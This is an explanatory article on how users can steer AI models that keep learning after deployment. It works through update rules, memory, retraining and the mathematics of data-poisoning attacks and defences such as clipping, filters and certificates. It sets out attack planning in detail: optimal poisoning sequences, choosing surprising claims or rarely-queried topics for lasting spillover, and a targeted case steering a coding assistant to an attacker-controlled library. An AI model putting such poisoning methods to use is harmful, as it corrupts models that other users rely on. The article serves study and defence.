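# How users can steer AI models that keep learning after deployment

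## Fixed models, updating models and what users can change in each

A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers called weights, or parameters. During training, a developer runs examples through the model, measures how wrong each output is, and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. Inference happens after training, when the model uses its weights to respond to a user's question or file. Many language models in service keep their weights fixed once training ends, as Metales and Grabenheinrich note in *Surprise Alone Learns Lies* (2026). Users of these models can affect the answers in their own conversations, but nothing they type changes the weights.

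Other systems keep training while they are in use, updating the model on the text users send or their reactions to its answers. Users of these systems can also change how the model answers later, often for other people, by typing, clicking or rating. They can do this deliberately or accidentally, and how much influence they have depends largely on engineering details, starting with the formula that turns new data into changes to the model.

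### What an update rule does with new data

That formula is the update rule, and the most common kind is gradient descent. The system computes a loss, a number for how badly the current weights predicted the new data. It then computes the gradient, which gives, for every weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight grew. Finally it moves every weight a little way in the opposite direction. Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, write the rule for a language model that trains on the text it is reading:

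Wₜ = Wₜ₋₁ − η∇ℓₜ(Wₜ₋₁)

Here Wₜ₋₁ is the model's weights before it reaches the t-th token (a word or piece of a word), ℓₜ is the loss on predicting that token, and ∇ℓₜ is the gradient of that loss. The step size η sets how far one update moves the weights.

Suppose a coding assistant had a single weight, w, its guess at how many spaces programmers indent by, and that w starts at 2. A user opens a file indented by 4 spaces. If the loss is the squared error, (4 − w)², the gradient at w = 2 is −4, and a step size of 0.1 moves the guess to 2.4. Every user now gets the new guess. A second identical file moves it to 2.72, and after ten such files it is about 3.8.

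Systems often average the gradient over a batch of examples before taking one step. If the first user's file had been in a batch with nine files indented by 2, the average gradient would have been −0.4 and the guess would have moved only to 2.04. How much a user's example changes the model therefore depends on the other examples in the batch as well as on the step size. A real model has millions or billions of weights, and one example shifts many of them at once, so its side effects on other answers are hard to predict.

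The new data need not include separate correct answers. In the rule above, the user's text supplies them, because the model predicts each token and then reads the actual one. Other systems use a reward, a number the training system assigns to an output, such as a score derived from a thumbs-up. Preference tuning works similarly, making well-rated answers more likely and badly rated ones less likely. Whoever supplies the text or the ratings therefore supplies part of the training signal.

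### One coding assistant, four ways of running it

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) uses an imaginary coding assistant, CodeBot, to explain the difference between fixed and updating models. The example works equally well for models that fall between the two.

If CodeBot is a static model, its developer trains it on code repositories, freezes the weights, tests the result and releases it. Its weights and internal statistics then stay the same until the next release, whatever users send, so a programmer will see the same mistake again even after correcting it many times.

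Operators accept this for at least two reasons. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) says current language models are largely static because of catastrophic forgetting, the loss of old skills as a network learns new ones. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) identifies the loss of certification as the main drawback of updating. A released model accumulates benchmark reports, integration tests, reviews by people who tried to provoke bad behaviour, and sometimes an outside sign-off, all of which refer to one exact set of model weights. This second reason would remain even if forgetting were completely solved.

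In **periodic retraining**, the developer collects data from use, trains a new version separately, tests it and then releases it. CodeBot's users now have some influence on version 2, through the logs. GitHub, the code-hosting company, runs its Copilot assistant partly this way. It announced that from 24 April 2026 it would train models on prompts, accepted code and thumbs ratings from individual subscribers who do not opt out. A user's input takes effect only after a delay, during which the developer has at least one opportunity to filter the data or reject the new version. Someone trying to steer the model has to wait for the release to find out whether the attempt worked.

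**Online learning.** CodeBot's weights update repeatedly as users accept suggestions, reject them or type corrections. After six months the weights differ from the ones the evaluators tested. The Oxford piece concludes that test results expire and suggests, among other remedies, automatic re-testing once a model has drifted too far.

Online learning and periodic retraining differ in degree. Google's *Production ML systems*, a course for engineers, uses one term, dynamic training, for models trained "continuously or at least frequently". The suggestion model in the code editor Cursor falls somewhere in between. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) reports that it takes 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new checkpoint (a saved version of the weights) and collect the data for the next training step. Users' influence depends less on the label than on how long each update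 cycle takes and whether anyone tests the new weights before they go live.

In **test-time adaptation**, the system adjusts the model using the unlabelled inputs it receives during use, before or while it answers them. This doesn't require user feedback, such as clicking "accept". For example, CodeBot might take gradient steps on the text of a long file as it reads, then suggest code with the updated weights.

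Saka (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn While They Think?*, tested a minimal version of this on several open models. After each 128-token chunk of a document, the system took one gradient step on a subset of the weights, and it restored the original values before the next document. In models with the standard attention mechanism, prediction loss fell by 5 to 8%, although the adjustable weights changed by only about 0.2% or less. But when Saka shortened the documents and asked questions about them, updating the weights on the full text beforehand recovered none of the lost accuracy, because the models had learned style and vocabulary instead of facts. With this method, a user's file would change CodeBot's style more readily than its factual knowledge. Saka notes that gains in retrieval have been reported for methods that train a model in advance to use such updates, so the result may not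 apply to them.

Reports that a model "updates its own weights" can be misleading. *Delayed Supervision for Test-Time Language Models* (2026) distinguishes "fast weights", which change with the current sequence and serve as its memory, from the slow parameters, which stay fixed during use. A system can update its fast weights thousands of times a day without carrying anything from one user to the next.

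Some systems adapt without any gradient step by recomputing only their batch-normalisation statistics, the mean and variance that some neural networks use to rescale internal signals. They calculate these from whatever group of inputs they are processing, so one person's input can alter another's result. The survey *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time* (2024) distinguishes methods that adapt to each input separately, to each batch, or online, with information carried over from earlier inputs. Adapting afresh to each batch keeps errors from building up across batches. The survey focuses on accuracy, but adapting this way also prevents an attacker from building up an effect over many visits.

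### Whom the influence reaches, how long it lasts, whether it adds up

To compare these arrangements, we can ask whether an influence reaches only the person who exerted it or others too, how long it lasts, and whether many small influences add up to the effect of a large one. The table covers the first two questions for six channels of influence and shows how an operator or user can undo the change.

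| Channel | Who is affected | For how long | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt text | Anyone whose conversation contains the text, including text from a web page or file that someone else wrote | That conversation | Remove the text or start a new conversation |
| Stored memory | One user, or everyone who shares the memory | Until someone deletes the entry or it expires | Delete the entry |
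| Batch statistics | Everyone whose inputs the system processes in the same group | That group, or longer if the system keeps a running average | Recompute from other inputs, or return to the statistics from training |
| Temporary weight changes | The person whose document or session caused them, if each session has its own copy | Until the reset | Reload the original weights |
| Lasting weight changes | Everyone the updated model serves | Indefinitely, though later updates may wear the change away | Restore an earlier checkpoint, or try to remove the influence of particular data |
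| Periodic retraining | Everyone who uses the new release | Until a later release that lacks the effect | Return to the previous release, or retrain without the data |

Users often mistake stored memory for learning. When an assistant recalls a name or a preference from last week, the software has usually looked up a note and inserted it into the prompt, without changing the model's weights. The developer decides who else can see the note. In Copilot's memory feature, GitHub keeps personal preferences to the user who prompted them but makes facts about a code repository available to everyone who uses the feature there. Unused entries disappear after 28 days. Microsoft's *Use memory with agents in VS Code* warns that asking the agent to forget one of these cloud memories only downvotes it, and that users must go to the settings page to delete it permanently.

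Even so, a note is far easier to correct than a weight, because someone can find and delete it. For this reason, *RADE* (2026), a proposed framework for deploying language models, recommends keeping recent facts and preferences outside the model. It recommends updating weights less often and using regression tests to check that old abilities still work. Storing information outside the model makes changes reversible, but it doesn't make the information more trustworthy. Metales and Grabenheinrich observe that a poisoned document store misleads a model just as a poisoned stream of training data does.

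A claim that a model accepts into its weights seems to persist in only some later answers, although the paper says it persists in all of them. In the paper's own tests, small models trained on a stream of claims stated the new true facts 71 to 79% of the time when asked in the original wording, and 39 to 41% of the time when asked in a paraphrase.

Restoring a checkpoint is quick if the operator has kept one and knows how far back to go, but it also discards everything useful the model has learned since. Removing only what the model learned from unwanted data is harder. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes two families of "machine unlearning". Exact methods retrain the model without the unwanted records, either from scratch or from a checkpoint. Approximate methods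 adjust the existing weights to cancel the records' influence, which takes less computation but gives weaker guarantees.

Prompt text accumulates only within a conversation, and temporary weight changes accumulate only until the reset. Memory entries accumulate as a list that someone can read. Contributions to lasting weights blend together, so in the indentation example, ten users could each have supplied one file, and the final value of 3.8 would not show who had moved it. Users with opposite habits also partly cancel each other out. Periodic retraining combines contributions in much the same way, but the developer still has the logs and can check them for suspicious patterns before training.

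### Who does the steering

Ordinary users steer the model without meaning to. For example, someone who only wants working code steers it by accepting some suggestions and rejecting others.

A single attacker may try to poison a model, which means deliberately supplying training data to make it behave as the attacker wants. Other data dilutes the attacker's contribution, as with the one file among ten, and an obvious response is to open many accounts.

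A coordinated group has the advantage of numbers. *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues, 2026) defines algorithmic collective action as users coordinating changes to shared data to steer a model's behaviour. It presents this as a complement to regulation and to companies' own design choices, so a group may well be pursuing something its members regard as a public good. *Crowding Out The Noise* (2025) places the idea in a longer line of work on "data leverage", which includes data strikes, and notes that free-riding is a problem here too, since each member is tempted to leave the effort to the others.

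Users can therefore steer a model, and even cause harm, without hostile intent. The Oxford piece imagines CodeBot's users objecting when it refuses a request. One truthfully says that the code is for a penetration test, an authorised attempt to break into a system. If the weights update on whatever leaves users satisfied, thousands of such exchanges make CodeBot less likely to refuse, and the next person to object may have worse intentions. This is a thought experiment without measurements, but each step follows from the kind of update rule described above.

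An attacker can cause general or targeted harm. General harm degrades the model for everybody, as when someone floods CodeBot with broken code until its suggestions are useless. Targeted harm changes only a few chosen answers. For example, CodeBot might work normally except that it recommends a library the attacker controls when someone asks for a tool to read dates. Vassilev and colleagues observe that general degradation usually shows up in standard performance figures, whereas targeted poisoning is notoriously hard to defend against. Metales and Grabenheinrich ran into the same difficulty. They tested whether each update had damaged the model's unrelated knowledge and cancelled the updates that failed. The test slowed learning and did not filter out the lies, because a lie about one fact barely affects what the model knows about others.

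Attackers also differ in what they know. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the whole system, including its weights and training data, and can calculate how an input will affect the model before sending it. In a grey-box attack, the attacker knows only part of this, perhaps the model's design but not its weights, or the weights but not the training data. In a black-box attack, the attacker has little more than a customer's access and must experiment. Vassilev and colleagues call black-box attacks the most practical and say the main reason to study white-box attacks is to test a system against the worst case. These categories are harder to apply to an updating model, because an attacker who gets a copy of the weights on Monday may have only an approximation of the deployed model by Friday.

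## The mathematics of how far chosen inputs can move a learner

The simplest system that learns from its users keeps one running average. Suppose CodeBot stores a score for a code library, on a scale from −10 to 10, and recommends the library once the score passes 0.5. Honest users all rate the library 0, so the score starts at 0. After each rating, CodeBot applies this rule:

new score = old score + η × (rating − old score)

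With a step size η of 0.01, the score moves one hundredth of the way towards each new rating. This update is again gradient descent, on the loss ½(rating − score)². The indentation guess was also a running average, with a step size of 0.2.

The right-hand side equals (1 − η) × old score + η × rating, so each update multiplies all earlier contributions by 1 − η. A rating that arrived k updates ago therefore has a weight of η(1 − η)ᵏ in the current score. With η = 0.01, the newest rating has a weight of 0.01, and a rating from 100 updates ago still has about 0.0037.

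An attacker who wants CodeBot to recommend the library sends ratings of 10. After m of them in a row, the score is 10 × (1 − 0.99ᵐ), which is 0.49 for five ratings and 0.59 for six. Six false ratings are enough, whether CodeBot had previously seen a hundred honest ratings or a billion. After the attacker stops, about 69 honest ratings undo half of the shift.

A plain average, which weights all ratings equally, is much harder to move. If CodeBot has already averaged 10,000 honest ratings, the attacker needs about 526 false ones to reach 0.5. But the shift fades more slowly, because the total number of ratings must double to halve it.

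| Learner | False ratings in a row to reach 0.5 | Honest ratings to halve the shift | Long-run score if 5% of ratings are false | Typical fluctuation around that score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running average, η = 0.1 | 1 | 7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Running average, η = 0.01 | 6 | 69 | 0.5 | 0.15 |
| Running average, η = 0.001 | 52 | 693 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Plain average, after 10,000 honest ratings | about 526 | about 10,500 | 0.5, approached very slowly | shrinks towards 0 |

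The fourth column is the same for every learner because the score settles near the average rating whatever the step size. If 5% of ratings are 10s and the rest are 0s, that average is 0.5. A small step protects CodeBot against a burst of false ratings, but it only delays the effect of a sustained campaign. It also delays CodeBot's response when honest users change their minds.

All these figures depend on the rating scale stopping at 10. Without that limit, one rating of 1,000 would move the score by 10 at η = 0.01. When the data have no natural limit, engineers can impose one by clipping, which caps how far any single input can move the model.

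Even when each input is limited, an attacker can move a learner further by sending many of them over time. Kloft and Laskov (2010) showed this for a simple intrusion detector in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*. The detector uses the average of past network traffic as its centre and flags anything more than a set distance from it as suspicious. An attacker sends a data point just inside the boundary, which pulls the centre towards that point. The boundary moves with the centre, so the next point can lie a little further out.

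If the detector weights all past points equally, i attack points move the centre by at most ln(1 + i/n) radii, where n is the number of points in its initial training data. With a fixed step of 1/n, they move it by i/n radii. For n = 100, moving the centre three radii takes at least about 1,900 attack points with equal weighting but only 300 with a fixed step. Kloft and Laskov note that equal weighting defeats the purpose of online learning, because the detector can no longer keep up with real changes in traffic.

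Those results assume that the attacker supplies all the new traffic. If the attacker supplies only a share ν, honest traffic pulls the centre back, and the pull grows as the centre moves further. In the fixed-step detector, this pull balances the attacker's push, on average, when the centre has moved ν/(1 − ν) radii. An attacker with 5% of the traffic can therefore move the centre about 0.053 radii, and one with half the traffic can move it one radius. This calculation assumes that the detector keeps accepting honest traffic however far the centre has moved. Kloft and Laskov call that assumption artificial and also analyse a detector that can reject honest traffic, with a limit on how many false alarms the attack may cause.

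### From one number to many weights

In a model with many weights, a short derivation from the update rule gives the size of an update's side effects on other answers.

Let f(x) be the model's output for input x. The system trains on an example with input u and desired output y, using the loss ½(f(u) − y)². The gradient of this loss is (f(u) − y)∇f(u), where ∇f(u) lists how sensitive the output at u is to each weight. One gradient step therefore changes the weights by

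Δw = η (y − f(u)) ∇f(u)

Now take some other input v. If the weights change only slightly, the output at v changes by roughly the sum, over all weights, of its sensitivity to each weight times the change in that weight. This sum is the dot product ∇f(v)·Δw. Substituting the line above gives

change in f(v) ≈ η × (y − f(u)) × [∇f(v)·∇f(u)]

The effect on v is the product of the step size, the model's error on the training example, and a measure of overlap between the two inputs. The overlap is large when the outputs at u and v depend on the same weights in the same way, and zero when they have no weights in common. It can also be negative, in which case raising the output at u lowers it at v. The approximation ignores terms that shrink with the square of the step size, so it works best for one or a few small updates.

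For example, suppose a slightly richer CodeBot predicts indentation by adding the weights that apply to a file: 2 for Python, 2 for JavaScript, and 0 for being in a test folder. A user opens a Python test file indented by 4 spaces. CodeBot predicted 2, so the error is 2, and with η = 0.1 the Python and test-folder weights each rise by 0.2. The prediction for Python test files therefore rises by 0.4. Predictions for Python files outside test folders and for JavaScript test files rise by 0.2, because each shares one weight with the user's file. Predictions for JavaScript files outside test folders do not change.

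Inputs count as "similar" here if the model treats them alike, which often matches human judgement but need not. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis, derives the corresponding formula for models that output probabilities and illustrates it on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. One update on an image of a 4 made the model more likely to classify a 9 as a 4, but hardly changed its predictions for a 0. The experiment used a large step size to make the difference visible. The pattern of which digits affected each other stayed fairly stable through most of training, so repeated updates on one digit could build up an effect on digits that look like it.

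Ren and Sutherland (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, extended this analysis to language models, covering preference tuning as well as training on example answers. Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025) measured spillover directly in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*. They trained language models on 1,320 short texts, one per experiment, with each text appearing in 20 to 40 consecutive batches of eight examples. After training on a text that linked joy with the colour vermilion, the model also suggested vermilion as a colour for polluted water, sand and human skin. Such effects were much weaker, though still present, when the prompt concerned an unrelated theme such as countries or jobs.

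Surprising texts cause the most spillover. Sun and colleagues could predict the spillover from the probability that the model gave the text's key word before training. Spillover was clear when that probability was below about one in a thousand and very small when it was higher. This fits the error term in the formula, which shrinks as the model gives the word a higher probability, so training on the word changes the model less. An attacker who wants a wide effect would therefore do better with a claim the model rates as very unlikely than with one it rates as moderately likely.

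The influence of all past inputs fades at the same rate in the running average, but not in a model with many weights. Suppose that after the odd Python test file, CodeBot sees thousands of ordinary Python files outside test folders, all indented by 2 spaces. These bring the Python weight back from 2.2 to 2 but leave the test-folder weight at 0.2, so CodeBot keeps predicting 2.2 spaces for Python test files indefinitely.

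In general, each later update multiplies what remains of an earlier nudge by roughly I − ηH, where I is the identity matrix and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss on the later data. For the running average, H is 1, which gives the factor 1 − η again. In directions that the later data don't constrain, H is zero and the nudge survives. So an attacker who picks a topic few other users ask about can expect the effect to last longer.

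A static model is the case η = 0, in which Δw and the change in f(v) are both exactly zero.

### Planning an attack on a stream

Early work on attacking online learners, between 2018 and 2023, used small models and mostly assumed a well-informed attacker. In *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning* (Wang and Chaudhuri, 2018), the attacker knows the learning algorithm, any defences and the entire stream of training data in advance, and can alter up to K examples. The learner limits every input to a fixed range, so the attacker can't succeed by using one enormous value.

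They distinguished two settings. In the semi-online setting, only the final model matters, as when a company trains on a stream of data and then releases the result. In the fully online setting, people use the model throughout, so the attacker tries to maximise the total harm over the whole stream.

The experiments used logistic regression, a simple classifier, on streams of 400 examples from four tasks, including spam detection and telling handwritten 1s from 7s. Except on a synthetic two-dimensional task, attacks that exploited the order of the data did more damage than flipping labels or using an attack designed for a fixed dataset. The semi-online setting appeared easier to attack.

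When the learner's step size stayed constant or shrank slowly, and attacks were judged only by the final model, the best attacks altered examples near the end of the stream, which is consistent with the weights η(1 − η)ᵏ. When the step size shrank quickly, the best attacks altered examples near the start. Learners with quickly shrinking step sizes were also the most vulnerable overall.

This is consistent with the case for plain averaging, which uses a step of exactly 1/n for the n-th input and so gives all inputs equal weight. If the steps are a fixed fraction of that size, the earliest inputs keep most of the weight, and later users can barely correct what an early attacker did to the model. Wang and Chaudhuri offered a similar explanation and suggested averaging the model's weights over many recent updates, though they did not test this. *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data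 Influence* (2024) reports that, in training more generally, examples seen early and late affect the final model more than those in between.

Knowing the whole stream in advance is unrealistic. Zhang, Zhu and Lessard (2019), in *Online Data Poisoning Attacks*, dropped that assumption by treating poisoning as a control problem, the kind of problem an engineer solves when steering a rocket or running a refinery. The state of the system is the model's current weights, together with the next honest data point. The attacker's control is the altered data point that the learner receives instead. The learner's own update rule then determines the next state:

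next weights = update(current weights, altered data point)

The attacker's penalty at each step has two parts, one for how far the model still is from the attacker's goal and one for how much the attacker altered the data. The attacker tries to minimize the total penalty over time, with later penalties counting slightly less. The goal can be a specific set of weights, a model as far as possible from a good one, or a wrong answer on one chosen input.

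The attacker in this version knows the update rule, the starting weights and the data seen so far, but not the future data. It uses past data to simulate what may come next, plans a series of alterations, carries out only the first, and then plans again. Zhang and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, which finds an attack strategy by trial and error and does not need a formula for the update rule.

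In a toy test, the learner tracked the centres of two clusters of numbers. The true centres were −1 and 1, the learner's estimates started at −2 and 2, and the attacker tried to move them to −3 and 3. Over 500 steps, the attacker's total score, where lower is better, was 3,643 with no attack and 1,256 if the attacker could see the future. Attacks using planning and reinforcement learning scored 1,265 and 1,267 respectively. Both made large alterations early to move the model to the target, then needed only small ones to keep it there.

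On ten real-data tasks, using logistic regression and a clustering method, the planner matched the all-seeing attacker in all seven cases where it had time to look 80 steps ahead. A short-sighted attacker, who optimised each step separately without considering the next model, did barely better than no attack.

Zhang and colleagues also bounded how much an attacker loses by having to estimate the data distribution. The excess cost is at most γCε/(1 − γ)², where γ is the discount factor, C the largest possible cost of one step and ε the error in the estimate. With their γ of 0.99, the total cost can't exceed 100C, so the bound is informative only if ε is below about 0.01. The experiments are better evidence that an attacker does nearly as well without knowing the future data. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (2025) develops certificates that bound the damage such adaptive attackers can do.

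### Where a sustained attack comes to rest

Control problems usually have to be solved by computer, and the solution is a sequence of actions. *Attacks on Online Learners* (Margiotta, Goldt and Sanguinetti, 2023) solves a simple case with a formula that gives the point where the model ends up if the attack never stops.

Their setup has a teacher, a student and an attacker. The teacher stands for the environment and supplies inputs with correct labels. The student is the model, which learns from each batch by gradient descent. The attacker alters the labels before the student sees them:

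altered label = (1 − a) × correct label + a × attacker's label

With a = 0 the label stays correct, and with a = 1 the attacker's label replaces it entirely. The attacker may also overshoot that label by setting a above 1. Altering labels carries a penalty that grows with a² and with a constant C, called the cost of attack, so a low C means a strong attacker.

Let d be the distance the student has moved, with d = 0 when it matches the teacher and d = 1 when it matches the attacker's target. Take a linear model and very large batches, so that chance differences between batches disappear. If the attacker keeps a constant, the student learns the altered labels exactly and ends at d = a. The attacker's cost per step is then proportional to

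(1 − a)² + Ca²

where the first term is the remaining gap to the target and the second is the price of altering the labels. Setting the derivative with respect to a to zero gives a = 1/(C + 1). The student therefore comes to rest at

d = 1/(C + 1)

When attacks carry no penalty (C = 0), the student ends up exactly at the attacker's target. At C = 1 it moves halfway there, and at C = 9 a tenth of the way.

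The student's weights change smoothly with C, but its accuracy can change abruptly. Suppose the task is to sort inputs into two classes and the attacker wants every answer reversed. The target weights are then the teacher's weights multiplied by −1, and the student's weights settle at (1 − 2d) times the teacher's. At C = 1.1 this factor is about 0.05, so the outputs are tiny but still have the right sign, and every answer is correct. At C = 0.9 the factor is about −0.05 and every answer is wrong. Accuracy therefore falls from 100% to 0 as C drops past 1. An operator who monitors only accuracy would get no warning of this fall, but one who also monitors the size of the outputs would see them shrink beforehand.

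With smaller batches, chance matters, and the exact optimum is hard to find. Margiotta and colleagues therefore analysed a greedy attacker, who looks one step ahead and gives the harm at that step a large weight to stand in for the future. This is why their greedy attacker does well while the short-sighted one in the 2019 experiments did badly. If the attacker applies the same a to every label in a batch of P examples, the average student comes to rest at

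d = 1/((P/(P + 2))C + 1)

At C = 1 this gives 0.75 for batches of one, 0.545 for batches of ten and 0.5 for very large ones. With small batches, the attacker moves the student further while altering the labels less. The average a is 0.25 for batches of one and about 0.45 for batches of ten. This is because an attacker who alters one example at a time can concentrate its changes on the examples that move the student most, whereas in a larger batch it has to use the same a for every example.

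This protection disappears if the attacker can choose a separate alteration for each example. The student then settles at 1/(C/3 + 1), which is 0.75 at C = 1 for any batch size. Large batches alone are therefore a weak defence against someone who writes each input individually.

A more realistic version lets the attacker alter only a fraction ρ of each batch. For large batches, the resting point becomes approximately 1/(C/ρ + 1), which is equivalent to dividing the attack cost C by ρ. If the attacker alters 5% of the examples and C = 1, the student moves only about 4.8% of the way.

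Under the formula, someone with 5% of the data could still take over completely if attacks took little enough effort, but only because the attacker may overshoot without limit. In this large-batch case d equals ρ × a, so reaching the halfway point with 5% of the data requires a = 10, which means pushing each label ten times as far as the attacker's own target. A thumbs-up button limits how far each input can push. If a limit of this kind keeps a from exceeding 1, the student moves at most 5% of the way, just as the library score settled at 5% of the false rating.

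Margiotta and colleagues tested the theory on two image tasks. To classify handwritten 1s and 7s from MNIST, they trained all the weights of a logistic regression model and of LeNet, a small image network. To classify cats and dogs from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, they took two larger networks already trained on a large image collection, VGG11 and ResNet18, and updated only the last layer. In every case the student's distance from the teacher roughly followed the predicted curve, accuracy collapsed once the penalty for attacking was low enough, and smaller batches made the model easier to move. The match was looser for the larger networks because their training included weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero whether or not anyone attacks. The LeNet results come from single runs.

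These checks support the shape of the curves, but the attacker in them has powers that real users lack. It intercepts data on the way to the model and changes other people's labels, whereas a user can normally only add examples. It also sees the correct labels and the current weights, which it needs to calculate each move, while customers of a hosted model see only its answers. On a real service, an attacker faces the cost of opening accounts and the risk of a ban. These need not grow with the square of the change to a label, so C has no obvious counterpart there.

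Margiotta and colleagues name further limits. Their analysis assumes an attacker who cares about long-run results, which complex models can take a while to reach, and a learner that doesn't defend itself. It also assumes that the honest data come from a source that never changes. Real users change their habits, adopt new tools and disagree with each other, and most aren't trying to steer the model toward any target.

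Most of these differences make real users weaker than the attacker in the model, but honest data that changes over time can help an attacker by making a deliberate shift harder to spot. *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Hu and Duan, 2026) studies learners that do defend themselves while training on a sequence of tasks. It considers a family of methods that penalise each update for moving the weights too far from their previous values.

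They proved that, for some learning problems, no method in this family can guarantee that the error shrinks towards zero if an attacker shifts the data in a constant share of the tasks, even if each shift is limited in size. Guarantees are possible if the attacker poisons only a fixed number of tasks, however long training continues, or adds only limited noise that averages to zero.

Hu and Duan's explanation is that a persistent shift looks statistically the same as a legitimate change in the data. CodeBot's library score has this problem. If 5% of the ratings are 10s, they could come from an attacker or from a minority of programmers who love the library. The score settles near 0.5 either way, and the ratings alone aren't enough to tell which it is.

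## Proved limits on outside influence

A learner that can't tell an attacker from an enthusiast can still limit how far either of them moves it. The simplest way is clipping. In CodeBot's running average, it caps the gap between the new rating and the old score, here at 1 in either direction:

new score = old score + η × clip(rating − old score, −1, 1)

Suppose again that 5% of ratings are 10s and that honest ratings are exactly 0. With clipping, a false rating raises the score by η instead of nearly 10η, while an honest rating lowers it by η times the score. These effects balance when 0.05 × 1 = 0.95 × score, so the score settles at about 0.053, compared with 0.5 without clipping. An attacker who wants CodeBot to recommend the library therefore needs to supply a third of all ratings instead of a twentieth.

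The protection ends abruptly when the attacker's share of the ratings reaches one half. With 51%, the attacker outweighs the honest users and pulls the score almost all the way up, until it settles at about 9.

Clipping also slows the effect of honest ratings. If the library improves and everyone starts rating it 10, an unclipped score with η = 0.01 reaches 5 after 69 ratings, while a clipped score takes 500. A step size of 0.1 would reduce that to 50, but then five false ratings in a row could raise the score to 0.5. Clipping also gives less weight to a sincere minority. If 40% of programmers rate the library 10 and the rest rate it 0, the average is 4, but the clipped score settles at 0.67.

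### Filters, and why easy problems are safer

A filter rejects suspicious inputs outright. *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning* (Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri, 2019) analyses four filters for logistic regression trained on one example at a time. The attacker knows the model, the filter and the whole honest stream, can insert examples anywhere in that stream, and wants the final weights to match a chosen target.

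The simplest attack inserts examples that point straight from the current weights towards the target weights. An input labelled negative has the same effect as its mirror image labelled positive, so for negative examples the mirror image must point towards the target. Each example closes at least a fixed fraction of the remaining gap. If that fraction were a tenth, 22 examples would leave at most about 10% of the gap and 44 would leave at most about 1%. The table shows when each filter allows this rapid poisoning and when it makes the target unreachable.

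| Filter | What it accepts | Poisoning is rapid when | The target is unreachable when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size limit | Any input up to a maximum size | Always | Never |
| Trusted labels | Inputs up to a maximum size, with labels from an annotator and not from the attacker | Accepted inputs include arbitrarily small ones that point towards the target | All accepted inputs lie in a convex region that contains none pointing towards the target |
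| Distance from the class average | Inputs close to the average for their label | The limit is loose enough to admit an all-zero input | Both class averages point away from the target, and the limit admits nothing that points towards it |
| Slab | Inputs close to their class average, measured only along the line joining the two averages | The limit is loose enough to admit an all-zero input | The limit shuts out the all-zero input, and the attacker wants to move the weights against the difference between the classes |

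The impossibility proofs use the fact that every update adds a positive multiple of an accepted input to the weights. If no mixture of accepted inputs points from the starting weights to the target, the weights can't reach the target, however many inputs are used.

For filters that meet neither condition, the outcome depends on details. In one example, a model has a single weight that starts at 0.5, the attacker's target is 1 and the step size is 1. Without a filter, one input of size 1.63 moves the weight to the target. If the filter accepts only inputs of size 10, the attacker needs at least 8 of them, and at size 20, at least 551, because the model already classifies such large inputs confidently and barely learns from them. If the filter accepts only inputs of size 2.5, the first one moves the weight past the target to about 1.06, and the attacker can't bring it back.

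In experiments on four classification tasks, the slab filter did best. It could make the target unreachable while accepting 70 to 80% of honest examples.

Those results concern only the final model. When people use the model throughout training, the outcome also depends on how quickly honest data repairs the damage. Wang and colleagues proved this with two extreme cases. Both use the same learner, the same size limit, and an attacker who adds one false example for every ten honest ones.

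In the first case, the input is either 1 or −1 and the label is its sign. Every honest example teaches the model everything it needs, and the attacker can't cause errors on more than 10% of the honest examples. In the second case, the model has 10,000 weights. Each honest example carries information about only one of them, but a false example can change all of them. With probability above 99%, the attacker can make the model mislabel at least half of the first million honest examples.

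The experiments with 10% false examples followed the same pattern. Errors were lowest on a breast-cancer task with nine features and highest on a film-review task with 100. When the filters were weak, the attacker caused more mistakes on the film reviews than the number of false examples it sent. A service that learns many rarely used facts from its users is more like the film-review task than the breast-cancer task.

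A stricter filter didn't always help, because it also rejected honest examples and slowed learning. In these experiments, errors were usually lowest when the filter kept 70% or 90% of the honest data.

Wang and colleagues set these filters using clean data that the attacker couldn't touch, which a deployed system may not have, and then left them fixed. A fixed filter will reject more and more honest inputs as users' habits change, but one that keeps adapting can drift with the attack, as Kloft and Laskov's intrusion detector did.

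### A ceiling on what an adaptive attacker can do

*Keeping up with dynamic attackers* bounds the harm an attacker can cause, whatever weights produce it. Proving only that the attacker can't reach one particular set of weights wouldn't rule out other harmful ones. The bound holds even if the attacker watches the model after every update and chooses the next input accordingly.

At each step, the learner receives the attacker's input with a fixed probability, say 5%, and an honest input otherwise. The attacker can choose any input from a permitted set. Harm is a number that depends on the model's current weights, such as its average error on a set of questions. The certificate is an upper bound on the long-run average harm that holds for every attacker strategy.

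To compute one, choose any function V that assigns a number to each possible setting of the weights. Then, for every setting and every input the attacker might send, work out

expected V(next weights) + harm(current weights) − V(current weights)

The largest value this expression can take is a valid ceiling on the average harm over a long run. Each step's "next weights" are the following step's "current weights", so the V terms cancel when the expression is averaged over the run. The average harm therefore equals the average of the expression, which can't be greater than its maximum.

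To test this on CodeBot's unclipped library score, let the harm be the score s itself, with η = 0.01 and V(s) = 100s. If the attacker's rating is z and honest ratings are 0, the expected next score is 0.99s + 0.0005z. The expression becomes 99s + 0.05z + s − 100s = 0.05z. Ratings cannot exceed 10, so the long-run average score cannot exceed 0.5. An attacker who sends 10 every time reaches that level, and one who watches the score and adapts cannot raise the average any higher.

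The ceiling applies to the average, so six false ratings in a row still push the score past 0.5 for a while.

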